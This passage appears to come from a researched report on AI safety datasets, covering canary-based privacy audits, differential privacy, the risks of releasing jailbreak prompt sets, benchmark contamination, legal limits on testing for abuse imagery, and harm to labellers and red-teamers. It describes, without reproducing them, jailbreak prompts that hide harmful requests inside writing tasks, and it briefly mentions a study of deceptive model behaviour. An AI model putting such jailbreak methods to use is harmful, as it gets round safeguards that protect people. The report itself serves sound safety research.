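Canaries that began normally and ended strangely left clearer traces than the strangest ones. A model memorizes a string of nonsense well but rarely produces it when asked for a film review. Private messages often begin normally and end strangely too, as when an ordinary request for help ends with an unusual name or a password.

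A larger test by Google researchers found stronger leakage. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. They planted 3,000 canaries, 10 times each in the main experiment, and kept another 3,000 out. After training a model on the emails, they had it write 100,000 synthetic ones. They then trained a second model on the synthetic emails alone and gave each canary *c* a score:

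log Pr(*c* | model after training) − log Pr(*c* | model before training)

A high score means the synthetic emails made the canary seem more likely. Planted canaries tended to score higher than the others, even though the second model had never seen the original emails. In some cases the researchers could reconstruct the end of a canary from its beginning. This attack was much more sensitive than an older one that counted pairs of neighbouring words, because a canary can slightly change many synthetic emails without appearing in any of them.

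A secret that someone mentions once is less exposed than a canary planted 10 times, and the canaries made up 6.4% of the training data. Mitchell and colleagues also found that publishing only synthetic emails revealed considerably less than publishing the model. Still, their result shows that a dataset isn't safe just because a model wrote it.

A test that finds no leakage is weak evidence of safety, because a better attack might succeed. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, simple attacks of this kind often fail on large language models while more advanced ones succeed. A builder who tried only a simple attack could therefore miss a leak and report in good faith that there was none.

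### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result. It applies to all possible attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. A random process *M*, such as training a model and generating text with it, is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs:

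Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and should be far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset. Developers meet this condition by limiting how much any single example can change the model during training and adding random noise to each update. Anything the finished model writes has the same protection, provided nobody consults the private data again.

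ε is an exponent, so the difference between 1 and 8 is much larger than it looks. In the table below, an attacker is trying to work out whether the dataset includes the vet's conversation. The figures don't account for δ.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Most that one record can multiply the chance of any output** | 2.7 times | 2,981 times |
| **An output with a 1-in-10,000 chance without the record** | At most 0.03% with it | At most 30% with it |
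| **An attacker who was 50% sure** | At most 73% sure | At most 99.97% sure |
| **An attacker who was 1% sure** | At most 2.7% sure | At most 97% sure |

The guarantee prevents an attacker from learning much at ε = 1, but allows near certainty at ε = 8. These are worst cases, and real attacks are usually much less successful. But because the mathematics alone doesn't rule out serious leakage at ε = 8, a company has to rely partly on tests with canaries to argue that its data is safe. Mitchell and colleagues found that their canaries could leave detectable traces in models trained with differential privacy, even where older kinds of canary didn't.

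The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each conversation is one record and the vet has had 20, the limit for all 20 together is 20 times ε, so ε = 1 becomes ε = 20. The company should therefore treat everything from one user as a single record. Even that doesn't fully protect the brother if several relatives have written about him from their own accounts. Differential privacy also doesn't stop anyone from learning general facts, such as that vets often ask about drinking, and applying them to a particular vet.

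Differential privacy can severely reduce the quality of synthetic text. Xin and colleagues used it to generate synthetic patient descriptions and tested whether these helped a model answer medical exam questions. The model did worse with the descriptions than without them. A judge model also rated the text's quality 36% lower. The researchers generated the text with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so newer models may well do better.

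Differential privacy hides whatever is peculiar to one person. This is a particular problem for safety datasets, because testers often most want the unusual cases, such as a new kind of fraud that only one user has tried. A strong privacy guarantee will preserve common requests but tend to lose that one, and a better generator can't fix this. An expert could write an example of the new fraud instead, but somebody first has to notice it in the private data.

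### Publishing only totals

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing only statistics. Ko and colleagues reported counts and general patterns for the people they identified, but not their names or the evidence used to identify them. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour similarly give rates of failure without showing anyone's conversation.

Totals can still reveal individuals when the numbers are small. If a company reports that one vet in Millbrook asked about suicide last month, his colleagues may guess who it was. Two totals that are harmless separately can also reveal something when compared. Suppose a company reports that 12 of a clinic's staff asked about drinking. After the vet leaves, it recalculates the total from the same data without him and reports 11. Anyone who compares the two reports can tell that he had asked. Companies can reduce these risks by withholding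 small counts and by not publishing results for overlapping groups.

Differential privacy works much better for totals than for text. If each person can change a count by at most one, the standard method adds random noise that averages 1/ε in size. With ε = 1, a published count would typically be off by about one. That makes no practical difference to a count of 15,000 but makes a count of three almost useless, though counts that small most need hiding. Each further statistic about the same people weakens the protection, so a company can't publish an unlimited number.

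With only published totals, outsiders can't test a new model on the conversations, train a classifier on them or check whether the judge model misclassified a worried brother as someone in danger. As a compromise, Wen and Li are designing a hosted service for their interviews, where other researchers could run tests under controlled access. A similar service could let outsiders test models on real conversations without downloading them. Neither approach protects the original conversations, which the company still holds.

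## Can publishing harmful prompts cause harm, and how should they be released?

Publishing a safety dataset can cause harm even if it contains no personal details. Some of its contents may help people misuse models. The seriousness of that risk depends on what the files contain and how much of it a malicious reader could already get elsewhere. Publication can also make the dataset unreliable as a test, because developers may train their models on it.

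### What a malicious reader gains

A harmful question on its own gives almost no help to someone who wants to cause harm. For example, ControversialInstructions, the smallest dataset that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, consists of 40 prompts that test whether a model will write hate speech, and anyone who wants hate speech can already think of asking for it.

A prompt that has already worked against a model is more useful, because it saves the reader hours of trial and error. The Tencent team plans to publish all 3,489 prompts described in *Beyond Binary Labels*. The 11 models it tested gave unsafe answers to 2,401 of these prompts between 2% and 33% of the time. The other 1,088 hide a harmful request inside an ordinary writing task, and 8 of the 11 models gave unsafe answers to them more than 40% of the time. The paper also shows which models did worst, so a reader would know where to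 try the prompts.

Those figures probably overstate the danger. The team ran its own copies of the models without the filters that companies often add to their products, so the prompts may work less often against a commercial chatbot. People who run their own copy of an open model have other ways to weaken its refusals. The prompts would be most useful against a commercial product whose developer hasn't yet dealt with that style of request.

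Computer security researchers who find a fault often tell the company privately and give it time to fix the fault before they publish. That works well for a fault in one product, but a style of prompt that succeeds against eight models from several companies has no single fix, and nobody can update the copies of models that people have already downloaded.

An answer labeled harmful may contain instructions that don't work, because a judge model usually checks only whether the answer breaks a policy. Publishing one more fraudulent letter also does little damage when any criminal can write one. But a single correct answer about a nerve agent could do great harm, and a tester can report that a model gave one without publishing the answer.

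Scoring notes need the same care. The Tencent checklists average about 4,000 characters and list the specific harms that an answer to a given prompt might contain. This is harmless for most subjects, but a very good checklist for a weapons question could show a reader what a complete answer includes.

A labelled training set carries a further risk, because people can use its harmful questions and answers to train models to comply with harmful requests. An attacker can also study the labels to guess what a classifier trained on them will miss. It is hard to know how often either happens, since people who misuse a dataset have no reason to report it.

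### The case for publishing openly

Much of the open safety data comes from people outside the AI companies. Röttger and colleagues found that academic or non-profit researchers alone produced 69 of the 144 datasets, industry teams alone produced 30, and the other 45 were joint projects. A company can test its models on its users' conversations, but a university group usually can't, so it depends on data that others publish.

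Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Because the dataset was public, someone could notice that it labeled a request for Frodo Baggins's personal data as harmful. Private datasets presumably contain similar errors that nobody outside the company can correct. Results from secret tests are also hard to compare. If two companies each report a failure rate of 1% on their own prompts, a customer can't tell which model is safer.

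Restricting access to datasets of harmful prompts mostly affects honest people. A fraudster can write a prompt or copy one from a forum in a few minutes, but a student who needs 100,000 labelled examples can't write them all. This is a strong argument for publishing bare questions and policy definitions. It is a much weaker argument for publishing working jailbreaks and dangerous answers, because an attacker needs only a few of them and most honest readers don't need any.

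### When developers train on the test

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of a certain kind of request, and a public test contains 1,000 such requests. The developer trains the model to refuse 800 of them, and it memorises these without learning anything general. Its failure rate on the test falls to 4%, but it still fails on 20% of the other requests of this kind that users send.

The developer hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, since teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is the point of safety training. But it is a mistake to keep presenting the test score as a measure of how the model handles requests it hasn't seen.

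This can easily happen by accident. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include published tests. Dataset builders also copy prompts from one another, so a developer who excludes a test's original file may still train on the same prompts from another dataset. The Polish classifier team found the benchmark in its training data only because it searched for matches.

Large companies have had the same problem. BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models released in 2022, has a unique marker string in its files so that developers can find them and exclude them from training data. Parts of BIG-bench still entered GPT-4's training data by accident, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its reported results.

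BIG-bench mostly tests general abilities, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a case involving safety research. Early versions of the model sometimes brought up details from an invented scenario in one of the company's studies of deceptive behaviour. Anthropic traced this to transcripts it had published from the study, which had ended up in the training data.

These cases show that test material gets into training data, but not how much it inflates safety scores. To measure that, a tester would need to compare the model's results on the old prompts with its results on new ones of the same kind and difficulty.

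A fixed test can also lose its value if developers keep adjusting their models to score well on it. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) report that even difficult tests written by experts soon become too easy for this reason. They built a program that searches the web for subjects that models still handle poorly, and estimate that 20,000 requests cost about $104. The hardest subject it found for translation was, unexpectedly, the difference between prisons and jails.

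Xu and colleagues studied translation and factual questions, not safety. Safety testers could replace their prompts in a similar way, but they would need a reliable judge to identify the prompts that models fail. New prompts also make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

### Choosing how to release a dataset

An alternative is to keep the test prompts secret, as MLCommons does with the official prompts for *AILuminate*. It gives developers a separate practice set and runs the official test itself, so developers can't train on the official prompts and attackers can't read them. However, outsiders can't check those prompts for mistakes, and if the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may be able to record them as they arrive.

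Even a hidden test becomes less informative if developers can take it repeatedly. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, and each fails at random on 5% of requests. With 1,000 test prompts, the best of the 20 will typically have a measured failure rate of about 3.7% by chance. Advertising that result would mean claiming an improvement that doesn't exist. Whoever runs the test can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or requiring developers to publish every result.

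| Release option | Example | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open publication** | *Beyond Binary Labels* (planned) | Anyone can check and reuse the data | Attackers can read it and developers can train on it |
| **Research licence** | BeaverTails, which forbids commercial use | Gives companies a legal reason to stay away | Does little to stop someone acting in secret |
| **Gated release** | *sharetrawl*, whose maintainers approve each reader | Creates a record of who has the data | Approved readers can pass on copies |
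| **Prompts without answers** | ControversialInstructions | Spreads no harmful instructions | Others can't check how testers scored the answers |
| **Hidden test run by a third party** | *AILuminate* | Keeps the prompts away from attackers and training data | Outsiders have to trust whoever runs it |
| **Marker string** | BIG-bench | Helps developers avoid accidental training | Fails if developers don't look for it or a copy omits it |

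Builders can combine these options. They might publish their definitions and a few hundred bare questions, with a marker string in each file, and keep the rest for a hidden test. Researchers who need to check the scoring could apply to see the answers. Builders could withhold working jailbreaks until the affected developers have had time to respond.

At the end of 2024, most dataset builders in the review by Röttger and colleagues were much less cautious. The most common licence, used for 58 of the 144 datasets, was the MIT License, which lets people do almost anything with the material. Only 15 datasets had licences that forbade commercial use, and 2 had stricter custom licences. Another 15 had no licence. In theory this restricts reuse, because copyright law gives no general permission to reuse someone's work, but in practice it tends to deter only careful companies.

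The choice of website also affects how much control publishers have over access. Half of the datasets were available only on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can download a public file without identifying themselves. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lets publishers require readers to accept conditions or wait for approval.

### Do people obey the conditions?

A licence can fail to prohibit the misuse that a dataset's builder worries about most. BeaverTails contains harmful answers, and its licence forbids commercial use. Someone who used it to train a model to comply with criminal requests, then gave the model away for free, might not break that condition. *Lumen-bench* asks that nobody train models to commit the violations it describes, which addresses the misuse more directly but has even less legal force.

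The best evidence on compliance comes from datasets of photographs. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined about 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. The creators of two collections withdrew them in 2019 after ethical criticism, but researchers continued to use both, partly through copies and altered versions. People who hide how they use a dataset are unlikely to comply more than these researchers, who published under their own names.

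Gated access can fail quickly. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted a copy on 4chan. A dataset could leak the same way, since it is usually smaller than a model and just as easy to copy.

Gates and conditions still deter casual misuse, and most companies with lawyers don't want to break a licence openly. A list of approved readers also lets a builder contact them when someone asks for a record to be deleted. But a builder shouldn't rely on a gate to protect anything that would be seriously dangerous if one reader leaked it.

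### Material that is illegal to make or possess

Safety testers sometimes want to know whether a model will produce material that is itself illegal, mainly child sexual abuse material. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that making or possessing such material is a crime in the UK even when the child is computer-generated. Researchers therefore can't store examples in a dataset, however good their purpose.

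Some researchers have acquired such images by accident. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion web images, included links to over 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse. Developers had already used it to train image generators. LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version the following year, but it couldn't delete the pictures that other people had downloaded. AISI still lists reliably detecting abuse images in training data as an unsolved technical problem.

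The law also makes testing difficult. The only direct way to test whether an image generator will produce abuse images is to ask it for one, and if it produces one, the tester may have committed a crime. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies trying to test this way were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". As a result, developers couldn't tell whether their safeguards worked.

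Text can be illegal too. A British law of 2015 makes it an offence to possess advice on sexually abusing children, so a safety dataset that included a chatbot's answer about grooming could expose its owner to prosecution. People with a legitimate reason to possess the text have a defence, but a researcher might have to prove that reason in court.

### Authorised testing in Britain

On 12 November 2025 the UK government announced a scheme to let approved organisations test AI models without breaking the law. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and has them removed, as possible testers. The bill behind the scheme already contained a narrower power to authorise tests for child abuse material, and the amendments extended it to advice on grooming, extreme pornography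 and sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, and its two sections on testing came into force on 29 June. They allow a minister to create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. The sections alone don't protect testers, and the government doesn't appear to have made any regulations under them by early December 2026. If it hasn't, a developer who runs these tests today faces the same legal risk as before the announcement.

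| | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Power to create a defence for authorised testers** | In force since 29 June |
| **Regulations containing the defence** | Apparently not made by early December |
| **New offence of making or possessing an AI tool for creating abuse images** | Not in force in late August |
| **Existing offences of making or possessing abuse images** | In force, including for images made by AI |

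The details need care because a badly run test could leak new abuse images, and a loose definition of a tester could give offenders an excuse. The minister who presented the amendments promised "rigorous conditions", as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records. The Act lets the government attach conditions to each authorisation, make it a crime to break them, charge testers fees, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. AISI is to help the Home Office design rules that prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

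But delay also causes harm. The Internet Watch Foundation found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Better testing by legitimate developers would prevent only some of these images, because offenders also adapt open models to make them and run those models privately.

Once the regulations exist, they will probably have limited use for dataset builders. The Act covers activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing technology. A tester might be able to keep an illegal image long enough to record the result, and perhaps show it to another authorised tester. Training a safety classifier on a collection of such images is harder to describe as testing. Publishing the collection certainly isn't testing, so any public benchmark will have to report failure rates without the images.

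The new offence concerning AI tools could affect people who hold only prompts. It will apply to anything made or adapted for creating abuse images, or for "facilitating" their creation, including "information in electronic form". In its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the UK government says the offence won't criminalise AI developers and is aimed at people who adapt models to produce such images. Even so, a file of prompts written to make an image generator produce such images might fall within the Act's wording. The Act recognises preventing crime as a defence, and someone who held the file for research could argue that this was their purpose, but they would have to prove it. The future regulations could remove that uncertainty for authorised testers, but not for independent researchers without authorisation.

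The scheme also depends on companies choosing to take part, because the Act's testing sections permit tests but do not require them. A developer that would prefer not to know what its model can produce can decline to apply. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the scheme but wanted testing to be compulsory.

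### The United States

American law treats wholly invented images differently. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appear to show children, because the ban covered material that was neither obscene nor made with real children. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that a US ruling on AI-made abuse images would not stand in Britain.

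Despite this difference, testing is legally risky for American developers. Federal law prohibits obscene images of children and images altered to show an identifiable child. A tester can't know in advance what an image generator will produce, or whether a face will closely resemble a real child from its training data. A company with offices or staff in both countries also has to follow British law.

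### Testing without producing the images

For now, developers have to rely on what AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods". A developer can check whether a safety classifier blocks written requests with the image generator switched off, so that no image is produced. This doesn't show what the generator would do with a request that got through. The developer can also search the training images for known abuse material using digital fingerprints supplied by child-protection organisations, so nobody has to exchange the pictures. This search generally misses new images.

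Another method is to test the same safeguards with requests for lawful material. For instance, a company that forbids all sexual images can check whether its product refuses to make them of adults. If it doesn't, the company has reason to fix the safeguards before release. A refusal would be reassuring but far from conclusive, because a model may behave differently when a request involves a child.

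## Who is harmed by reading and labelling the material?

Rules about publication protect people outside a project, but the people working on it see the material before it is published. Even when a team generates its prompts synthetically, someone usually checks a sample, and some people read or write harmful text for several hours a day.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes a workforce that includes experts such as doctors and security analysts, contractors from outsourcing firms, gig workers who earn a small fee per task, and unpaid volunteers. Some people do more than one of moderation, labelling and red teaming. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who work with harmful content, and 25 of them did at least two of these jobs.

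Junior people often do the work. *Organization Matters* (2025), which draws on interviews with 17 people who do or study red teaming, describes one team of four part-time interns. An employee elsewhere said that her managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men, who had complained or left, to women, whom the managers considered less likely to quit.

Pay is another common complaint. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that underpaid Kenyan workers still label data for AI companies and have formed a Data Labelers Association to fight for better conditions. In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists low wages, time pressure and a lack of mental health protections among data workers' problems.

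### Evidence from content moderators

The best evidence on psychological harm comes from content moderators, who check whether posts break a platform's rules. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. On standard questionnaires, 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression.

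A high score on a questionnaire isn't enough for a diagnosis, so the researchers also had trained interviewers assess 19 American moderators and 26 people in data labelling or technical support who didn't expect to see distressing content.

| | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|
| **Probable PTSD, by questionnaire** | 26% | 15% |
| **Current PTSD, by interview** | 5% | 0% |
| **Probable depression, by questionnaire** | 42% | 31% |
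| **Current mood disorder, by interview** | 16% | 0% |
| **Major depression at some point in life, by interview** | 58% | 27% |
| **Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire** | 11% | 38% |

The interviews identified PTSD in one of the 19 moderators, far fewer than the questionnaires suggested. They also identified a current mood disorder in three moderators and in nobody from the comparison group. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as an eightfold difference in risk, but three cases are too few to support a precise figure. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some of the depression may have started earlier. But the study included only current employees, so it would have missed anyone who had quit because of distress.

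It is also unclear how much the hours spent on such material matter. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, a survey of 167 participants, found that moderators who saw distressing content more often were more distressed. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco repeated the research with 160 moderators at an international company and found a similar pattern. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link with daily hours, possibly because employers had already capped them and few people worked long hours on such material.

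These results apply only partly to safety datasets. Most of the moderators had dealt with pornography, terrorism and child abuse, often as images or video, whereas someone labelling prompts may spend the day reading short requests for fraudulent letters. Labelling answers can be worse than labelling prompts when the model has complied with a harmful request.

### What is different about red teaming

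Red-teamers have to think of something harmful and then persuade a model to produce it, whereas moderators judge what someone else has made. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming can cause guilt and shame as well as distress. It is a position paper with no new data on red-teamers. It relies partly on comparisons with actors, therapists and war photographers, and partly on an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The participants showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, and even when she communicated only by text.

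Direct evidence is scarce. Nine of the 67 people surveyed for *AURA* did red teaming, as did seven of the 22 interviewed. One described absorbing the language of white supremacist blogs to use it in tests. *AURA* found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. But across the whole survey, people rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. Many participants got the survey from companies that agreed to pass it on, and 78% were full-time employees, so the survey provides little evidence about gig workers.

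In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how red-teaming affected 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities, a group that employers and others often look down on. For 45 minutes, the participants tried to make chatbots produce demeaning stereotypes about people like them.

Participants' distress rose on average by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers count as a large effect. They also thought less well of their group's standing, though their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

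The study had no comparison group doing an equally demanding but harmless task. It measured distress immediately afterwards, so it can't show lasting harm, and no participant later reported continuing distress. The researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and a company that skips this screening might see worse reactions.

### What machine generation saves

Radharapu and colleagues argued in their 2023 paper on AART that human red teaming exposes people to toxic content, tires them and puts an extra burden on marginalised groups. Researchers still use this argument for machine generation, and *PersonaTeaming* (2026) lists protecting people from overexposure as one reason for interest in automation.

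Checking only a sample can greatly reduce the amount people have to read. If two people each read 10,000 prompts at 30 seconds per prompt, they spend about 167 hours in total. If they each read a random 5% sample instead, they spend just over eight. Radharapu and colleagues read a similar share of their own dataset, 120 of 3,269 prompts.

The drawback is that some errors go unnoticed. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 prompts have the wrong label, and a pair of readers notices 90% of the errors in the prompts they read.

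| | Everything read twice | 5% sample read twice |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings** | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| **Wrong labels among the prompts read** | 600 | About 30 |
| **Wrong labels corrected** | 540 | About 27 |
| **Wrong labels left in the dataset** | 60 | About 573 |

A builder who finds 27 errors in a sample of 500 prompts can stop and fix the generator, but the sample may miss rare problems. If 20 of the 10,000 prompts contain a real person's address, the sample has about a 36% chance of including none of them.

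Whether sparing readers justifies leaving errors in a dataset depends on the subject. Reading a thousand requests for fake invoices is unlikely to traumatise anyone, so concern for the readers is a weak reason to leave hundreds of errors in a fraud dataset. It is a much stronger reason when the text describes the abuse of children. A builder can therefore set a different sample size for each policy category.

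Automation also depends on people having already read harmful material. A red-teamer in *Organization Matters* compared this to the chicken and the egg, because people label harmful content to train the tools that are meant to spare them from labelling it. Automation may still reduce total exposure, since one classifier can screen many datasets, but when a later project reports that nobody had to read anything, it is easy to forget the people who labelled the classifier's training data.

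### Why people may be left with the worst cases

Builders often send people the prompts that the models label differently or rate as most serious, rather than a random sample. Radharapu and colleagues present it as an advantage that machines can find the common problems while people concentrate on rarer ones.

This can make the job worse for the people who remain. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 prompts are severely disturbing, and 300 of these are among the 500 prompts the models send for review.

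| | Everything read twice | Random 5% | 500 prompts chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People sharing the work** | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| **Readings per person** | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| **Severe readings per person** | 50 | 25 | 300 |

With the chosen prompts, each person reads half as much as before but six times as many severe prompts. The project can truthfully report a 95% cut in readings, but severe readings have fallen by only 40%, from 1,000 to 600. Builders should report both figures and divide the severe prompts among more than two people.

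Pendse and colleagues warn of something similar in red teaming. Automated tools are likely to miss material that is unusual in their training data, so human testers may have to produce more extreme content than they handle now. Content moderation offers a precedent. According to Zhang, Suh and colleagues, early automation may have led companies to demand faster work from moderators without giving them more support. Some automated tools also flag harmless posts, which moderators then have to read.

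### The people who know a harm from experience

Removing people from the work can also remove those who would recognise harms that others miss. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study based a test on what he had heard about parents who wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. Another said that someone who hasn't experienced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions".

The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. They scored their own results and no outsiders took part, so this doesn't prove that they did better than outsiders would have. But Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did.

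Many of them also wanted to do the work. Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and some felt they were protecting others like them. Excluding them for their own good would have taken that choice away. Still, a company shouldn't give the same few people every painful task just because they are enthusiastic. People from a stereotyped group should also be free to test something else.

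*PersonaTeaming* guides a model's prompts with personas, which are descriptions of imagined attackers or users that people can edit. This keeps people involved with less writing, but a model playing a member of a group may repeat stereotypes that a real member would have spotted. It would be better to pay people with experience well to write a few seed prompts, and have a model produce the variations. Those people should then see a sample of the results, because the model may have lost the detail that made a seed useful.

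### Which protections have evidence behind them?

Imagining bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen, a popular piece of advice, doesn't seem to work. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could borrow the technique from journalism. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 202 online workers, who judged 32 images, many of them graphic. About half the workers were told to imagine the glass. They had just as many intrusive thoughts as the others, and their anxiety and mood were no better. One short session can't rule out a small benefit or one that comes with practice, but employers have no good reason to rely on the technique.

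McDonough and colleagues also review tests of other protections, and the results are mostly disappointing.

| Protection | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Limits on hours** | Several surveys link more exposure to more distress or worse sleep, but Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link |
| **Support from colleagues** | Moderators who use it report less distress |
| **Counselling** | Moderators who use wellbeing services don't report less distress |
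| **Blurring or greyscale** | Workers rate blurring as useful, but an experiment with blurred and grey images found no protection |
| **Pleasant images during breaks** | Moderators became more distressed in one test |
| **Resilience training** | Burnout stayed stable over three months, and resilience fell slightly |
| **Choice of topics** | Workers ask for it, but these studies didn't test its effect |
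| **Higher pay** | These studies didn't test its effect on mental health |

The findings on colleagues and counselling come from *Content moderator coping strategies*, an anonymous survey. They don't show that counselling is useless, since the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it. Counselling can also be badly designed. One worker in the *AURA* study called the sessions a waste because the rules forbade discussing problems outside work. Pendse and colleagues report that moderators worry about counsellors passing information to their employer. All nine red-teamers in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, but only five used it.

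Blurring does not work for text, so a builder could show labellers a model's summary of a long answer and let them open the full version if they need it. They would read less, but the summary might leave out the sentence that makes the answer harmful. Summaries are therefore reasonable for sorting material into broad categories but risky for deciding borderline cases.

Giving red-teamers prepared prompts may ease their guilt. *AURA* quotes one who found it reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this." This is one person's experience, but it suggests a benefit of synthetic prompts that would not show up in a count of how often people read harmful material.

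Time to talk with colleagues and limits on hours have the best support, though all of it comes from surveys, which can't prove cause and effect. Choice of topics and fair pay are justified without a clinical trial, because people are entitled to know what a job involves, to refuse parts of it, and to be paid more for unpleasant work even if the higher pay prevents no illness. But a right to refuse means little if it moves the material to someone with less power, as happened when the men stopped testing pornography. Kim and colleagues promised participants full payment if they stopped early, and one asked to stop ten minutes before the end. A gig worker who loses the fee by stopping is much less free to stop.

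Insecure work also makes it risky to complain. Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle with moderators who had developed PTSD, according to McDonough and colleagues. More recent disputes are often about jobs and pay. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a union asked a Barcelona court in September to cancel more than 2,000 redundancies at a contractor that moderated content for Meta. The union alleges that the layoffs retaliated against workers for exercising their rights. The contractor said it cut the jobs because its contract with Meta had ended.

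Red-teamers may have even less protection. Many work from project to project, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support that organisers choose to provide. Support from colleagues seems to help, but many red-teamers sign confidentiality agreements that can discourage them from seeking it. A company has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but it can still state in the agreement that people may talk about how the work affects them.

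## What do ethics statements and review boards check?

Kim and colleagues measured how red teaming affected 20 volunteers. A study like theirs normally needs approval from an ethics board, a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. A company that pays people to do the same red teaming without studying them usually doesn't need this approval. Ethics boards exist to protect research subjects, but safety datasets often affect people who aren't being studied.

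### When does a project involve human subjects?

The Common Rule, the main American rule, applies to research that federal agencies carry out or support. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2026) has the text as it stood in June 2026. Companies that fund their own research usually don't have to follow it, though some do voluntarily.

A board first asks whether the project is research. The US health department (HHS) defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge" (*Definitions for purposes of this policy*, 2020). If a company tests a chatbot only to decide whether to release it, the testing may fall outside that definition.

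The board then asks whether the project involves a human subject, meaning a living person whom the researcher interacts with to obtain information about them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. Information is private if people reasonably expect that nobody is recording them, or if they supplied it for a particular purpose and reasonably expect that it won't be made public. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or can "readily" find out.

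Safety datasets can fall outside the definition at each of these points. A model-generated prompt isn't about a living person, a public post isn't private, and a redacted conversation may not be identifiable. Research that involves human subjects can still be exempt, for example if it reuses publicly available identifiable information.

Canada's national policy, the Tri-Council Policy Statement, treats public material a little more strictly. Researchers can skip review only if they use nothing but information in the public domain and the people concerned have no reasonable expectation of privacy. The woman who wrote about suicide on a depression forum might expect some privacy even though anyone could read her post. A Canadian board could therefore want to review a study that an American board would treat as exempt. The American wording also has influence abroad, and Nanyang Technological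 University in Singapore uses almost the same definition in *What Is a Human Subject*.

| Material | Human subjects under the US rule? | Who may still be affected? |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts a model wrote from a policy** | No | Labellers, and anyone the model happens to name |
| **Public forum posts** | Usually not, or exempt | The authors and the people they describe |
| **Redacted conversations** | Only if the researcher can readily identify someone | Users and their relatives |
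| **Labels from paid annotators** | Usually not, if the project studies only the prompts | The annotators |
| **Measurements of red-teamers' distress** | Yes | The red-teamers, whom the board is there to protect |

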